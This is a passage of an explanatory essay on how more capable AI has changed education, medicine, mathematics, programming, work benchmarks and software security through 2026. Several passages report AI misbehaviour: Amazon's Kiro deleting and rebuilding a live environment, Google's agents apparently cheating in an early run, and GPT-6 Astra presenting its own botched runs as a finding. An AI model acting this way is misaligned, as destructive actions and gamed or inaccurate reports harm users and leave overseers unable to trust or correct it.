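AI could help with delivery in particular, because copying software is easier than finding another gifted counsellor. In 2024 Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tested this with 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Some tutors could ask an AI system called Tutor CoPilot to suggest what to say next. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils whose tutors had the lowest ratings. If the effect of Becoming a Man faded because its later counsellors were weaker, similar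 help might have preserved some of it.

AI can also teach directly. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria in June and July 2024, Martín De Simone and colleagues invited secondary school pupils to after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. After six weeks, the invited pupils' English scores had risen by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of pupils who had not been invited, a large gain for such a short programme. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from additional study with a teacher in the room.

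A more capable AI assistant does not always help pupils learn more. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils either an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had practised without AI, apparently because they had copied its answers. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils without AI.

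Health workers may also ignore good advice. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where an AI system warned some clinicians about possible mistakes. Managers first had to coach staff to act on the warnings. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than those without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, though most would have recovered anyway.

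The largest of these trials began in Sweden in 2021 and enrolled more than 100,000 women who came for breast cancer screening. For half of them, AI judged which scans needed two radiologists and which needed one. Kristina Lång and colleagues found that this method detected 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted the tumours that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the new method was no worse. The software assessed each scan in moments, but the researchers could not publish this result until 2026 because they had to wait two years after each woman's screening to see who became ill.

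## What more capable AI has changed so far

AI systems have become far more capable since 2024 while most other things have changed little, so these two years are a rough natural experiment. Much better AI should have quickly improved results on problems that were limited by intelligence, and made little difference at first to the rest. The experiment is far from clean, because AI companies also spent much more on computing and people got better at using the tools.

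### Problems with cheap checks

The clearest improvement is in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both calculations involve more products as the table grows, and a table with 13 rows has more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

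Students learn a shortcut that finds the determinant of that table in about 1,500 steps. Nobody had found anything similar for the permanent. The best general methods take roughly *n* × 2^*n* steps for a table with *n* rows. With 50 rows, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need almost two years to find the permanent, but only a fraction of a second to find the determinant. Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*. The proofs show that he was right. The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open because a computer can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, which might still allow a shortcut (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

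Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what Valiant meant, but it is far shorter than the proof.

In the same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. The Lean version of the proof was at first 17.4 million lines long. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In September, Claude had also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, largely by itself. A team led by the mathematician Kevin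 Buzzard had started the same translation in 2024 with five years of funding.

This is the optimists' strongest evidence. Very able people had worked on these problems for decades and hadn't needed a laboratory, a permit or anyone's cooperation, so what they lacked was better reasoning. Feedback still mattered, but it was very easy to get, because a computer can reject a wrong proof without a real-world test, and the error harms nobody.

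Even in mathematics, most attempts failed. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The success rate was about 9 percent, though more attempts per problem might have raised it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which a proof checker would catch.

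Another result shows that a proof alone doesn't establish practical value. The usual way to multiply two tables with *n* rows takes about *n*^3 multiplications, and OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, this suggests a billion multiplications instead of a trillion. But the exponent leaves out any constant factor that multiplies the method's work. If that factor were 10,000, the new method would be faster only for tables with more than about 215,000 rows. As Root.cz notes, the method's practical value depends on how well engineers can make it run on real hardware, so they will have to implement it and time it.

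### Experienced programmers with AI tools

In one careful trial, AI slowed programmers down, even though they can also check much of their work quickly by running it, which should have made AI useful to them early. In 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

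The programmers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew a great deal that nobody had written down, such as which untidy code had to be left alone because another program depended on it. The AI tools of early 2025 had no access to this knowledge. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the tools' suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest. Less experienced people on smaller projects might well have benefited from the tools.

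The tools used in that trial are now long out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people | −4% | −15% to +9% |

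In February 2026 METR judged its new figures unreliable. They showed the returning programmers saving nearly a fifth of their time with AI, after losing a fifth in the earlier study. The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

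Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30 percent. If she submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no time savings.

Newer tools also made time harder to measure, because some programmers had an AI agent working on one task while they did another and could not say how long either had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that programmers valued the tools, but they are a poor measure of speed, since programmers in the 2025 trial felt faster when they were actually slower.

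### More code and more failures

A team can write code faster without producing better software. In 2024, DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year, linked greater use of AI to slightly slower and less stable software delivery. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI released changes faster, but their releases were still less stable, meaning that more changes failed or needed urgent repair.

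DORA's surveys cannot show that AI caused either difference, since teams that adopt new tools early may take more risks in general. If AI was the cause, it was probably because writing code became faster while testing and review did not keep up. DORA concluded that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. One would expect this if good procedures and programming ability are poor substitutes for each other.

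More output can make users worse off even if the failure rate hardly changes. If a team makes 100 changes a month and 5 percent fail, its users experience five failures. If AI lets the team make 300 changes a month and 6 percent fail, they experience 18. The users also get about three times as many improvements, which may or may not make up for the extra failures.

Anthropic has gone further than almost any other company in using AI to write code. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, the company stated that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it themselves.

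Progress in the company's products has sped up much less. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The figures of 45 and 1.9 cover different periods and measure different things, and a point on the index may get harder to gain as the score rises. Even so, the difference suggests that typing code was only a small part of what limited AI research. Anthropic also has an incentive to present its tools favourably, and lines of code are a poor measure of value, because a program that does the same job in half as many lines is usually better.

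Many people worry that all this new code will break things, and companies that sell testing or security products often publish surveys that seem to support this worry. Aikido, a Belgian security firm, reported in late 2025 that about one in five of the organisations it surveyed had suffered a serious incident linked to AI-written code. This is weak evidence because Aikido sells protection against such incidents, respondents had to judge the causes themselves, and the survey had no comparison with code that people wrote. The comparison matters because if AI writes 90 percent of a company's code and each AI-written change is only half as likely to cause an outage as a human one, AI-written code will still cause 82 percent of the outages.

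Amazon's case shows how hard it is to assign blame for even one event. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service for tracking costs went down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had given the tool wider permissions than intended, and that the outage affected one service in one region. In March the newspaper reported that an internal briefing at Amazon's shopping business had listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of failures. Amazon responded that only one of those failures involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code.

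Both accounts of the December outage can be true. A more capable tool would probably have identified deleting a live system as a bad idea. A rule requiring someone else to approve such changes, whether a person or a program was making them, would also have prevented the outage, and Amazon introduced one afterwards. Very large failures can also happen without AI, as Microsoft's outage in November 2026 showed.

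### An operating system for $917

In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92. If agents can do this, the shortage of skilled programmers should soon matter much less.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The single prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write. In an earlier run, the agents appeared to cheat, so Google's engineers added safeguards and started again. Google reported that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but did not define what would count as either. Google had also built a system to stop and restart agents that got stuck.

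Google also did not check how much of the code the agents had copied. Simple operating systems are a common assignment for computer science students, and many are freely available online. Google did not publish the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so nobody outside the company could investigate any of this.

The length of the prompt matters to Brooks's argument that the hardest part of software is deciding what to build. If Google's engineers settled most of the design in thousands of lines of instructions, the $917 paid only for the remaining work. The achievement is much larger if the agents made most of the important decisions themselves, but judging which is closer to the truth would require seeing the prompt. An operating system is also unusually easy to specify because its designers can copy what earlier systems do, whereas a hospital that wants new scheduling software has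 no such example to give its agents.

Kapoor and Narayanan still count the project as evidence that teams of agents can work for a very long time without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more tests of this kind, because ordinary benchmarks cannot cover such large tasks.

### Whole jobs

In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which comes closer to measuring whole jobs. Its 240 projects, such as designing a product, animating a video or drawing up plans for a building, were paid work that had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable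 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is a huge improvement in 13 months, and its economic effect could be larger than the percentages suggest. Suppose a project costs £600 from a freelancer, while an AI attempt costs £20 and checking it costs £60. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, pays £80 plus £600 times the chance of failure. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, her average cost is £665, so she would do better to hire the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, it is £432. AI becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than about 13 percent of the time, so a tool can improve for years without affecting such a market and then change it within months.

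The index leaves out much of what makes work difficult for organisations. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team, and projects whose success could be judged only later, such as an advertising campaign. In the remaining projects, the client had already decided what they wanted and written it down. The writer and business school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) similarly limits his claim in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that this excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

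Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Still, all of their results would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted them.

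Small risks of failure add up in a task with many requirements, as they do in a machine with many parts. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 95 percent of the time, independently, it meets all of them only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it meets them all 82 percent of the time. The last few points of reliability on each requirement therefore raise the overall success rate more than all the earlier progress did. Epoch has already seen such a gain on one task. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so the researchers dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work.

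Some of the failures came from poor reasoning. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models, though it had the information to spot its mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. That looks more like a lack of practical skill, which designers acquire through years of feedback on their drafts.

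Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it risky to let them decide when a job is finished.

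The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that the benchmarks don't measure something that matters at work. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This weakness matters little when the problem is a mathematical conjecture, because it is clear what would count as an answer.

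Agents show the same weakness on everyday errands. ShellBench, a test from November 2026, gives them personal tasks in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts and some phishing messages. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical attempts at fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5 percent of the time. Noticing the school run doesn't take great intelligence, but the agent has to realise that it matters to a request about something else.

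Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. METR's best-known measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. At 80 percent, it reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam compared such estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. In real work, the tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time took people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark results would have predicted roughly six and nine hours, respectively.

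Part of this gap arises because METR bases its human times on a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a threefold or fourfold difference. The 80 percent threshold also makes the tools look less useful than they are. If the risk of a mistake is the same in every minute of work, a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on 16-minute tasks will succeed half the time on 50-minute ones. That may be enough for a researcher who can tell at a glance whether the result is right.

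### A backlog of security flaws

When AI removes one constraint, the next one becomes visible. AI systems have become extremely good at finding security flaws in software, which used to take scarce specialists weeks. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded fix.

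The share understates how many of the flaws maintainers will eventually repair, because some reports were recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Some of the flaws are probably minor. But the backlog grows because reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. If a project receives 50 reports a week and its maintainers can deal with ten, the backlog grows by 40 a week. If a model finds flaws twice as fast, it grows by 90. Nobody is safer until someone repairs the flaws, and attackers with similar models may find them in the meantime.

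Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data. In January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, largely because so many of the reports were worthless and written by AI. Better models have made more of the reports correct, which solves that problem but leaves the maintainers with more repairs to write and test.

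Large companies can do better at fixing flaws. *Krebs on Security* reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its own products in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft employs engineers, has automatic tests and has the authority to change its own code. This suggests that the backlog in shared software comes largely from how people organise and pay for its maintenance.

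AI can also write the repairs, and probably will write most of them. A maintainer would then mainly have to decide whether to trust the repairs. Where a project has thorough tests or formal proofs, a machine can do much of that checking too. Users still have to install the new version, and a hospital may be unable to update a scanner until its manufacturer approves the change. Each of these steps could be improved, but finding flaws faster does not speed up the steps that follow.

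### How long the gaps will last

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own evaluation, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

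*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of its examples is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. This supports the view that a hospital has to try a tool before trusting it. It is less clear what the example shows about intelligence, because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was therefore partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis, and a more careful designer could have noticed this without a hospital trial.

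Ordinary businesses have also been slow to change. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts AI's mathematical discoveries with a bank whose chatbot still cannot sort out a transfer. Gilbane Advisor's *Single-player AIs, Negotiating data access, AAF, ontology* (2026) quotes Mollick's explanation that AI is "still a single-player technology". A person can work with one system or direct many agents, but most organisations depend on people working with each other. Anthropic seems to agree that firms need more than a better model, since it has set up a joint venture, Ode, that places its own engineers inside other firms to help them use AI.

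The opposite case rests on how quickly AI has improved wherever researchers have measured it. Nearly all of its limits in 2025 proved temporary. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Epoch's highest score rose from 65 to 82 percent in about a month, though the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. In six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty.

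Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, expects the pace to increase (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks AI will begin to automate AI research within a year or two, as it has already begun to automate mathematics. He expects this to lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. Many of them could also work on the organisational problems, for instance by building new firms that have no old procedures to change.

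The speed at which gaps have closed so far is only a partly reliable guide. Researchers can track a gap only if they can score it, and developers can train a model to do well on whatever they can score, so the gaps with good records are probably the ones that close fastest. Naam found that, on real work at OpenAI, the length of task AI could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends predicted. But that record understates progress, because people give a tool messier tasks as they come to trust it, which makes its success rate lower than it would be on last year's work.

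Much depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics or the open-ended projects that Epoch's staff do. TasteVal, where a model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, suggests that parts of AI research are already fairly close to mathematics, though the rejected papers suggest that other parts are not. Narayanan takes the prospect of AI automating its own research seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no result from a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because each use of it would still have to spread through the economy.

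In medicine, for example, the two sides would have to settle whether drugs can be tested faster. Even if AI designs a hundred promising drugs a year, researchers still have to test whether they work in people, and trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues complain that sceptics usually end their argument there. They want to know whether researchers could speed up testing, perhaps by replacing some trials with computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. More capable AI would help build those simulations, but researchers would still need time to check them against real patients, as Kevin Kelly's argument about simulation implies.
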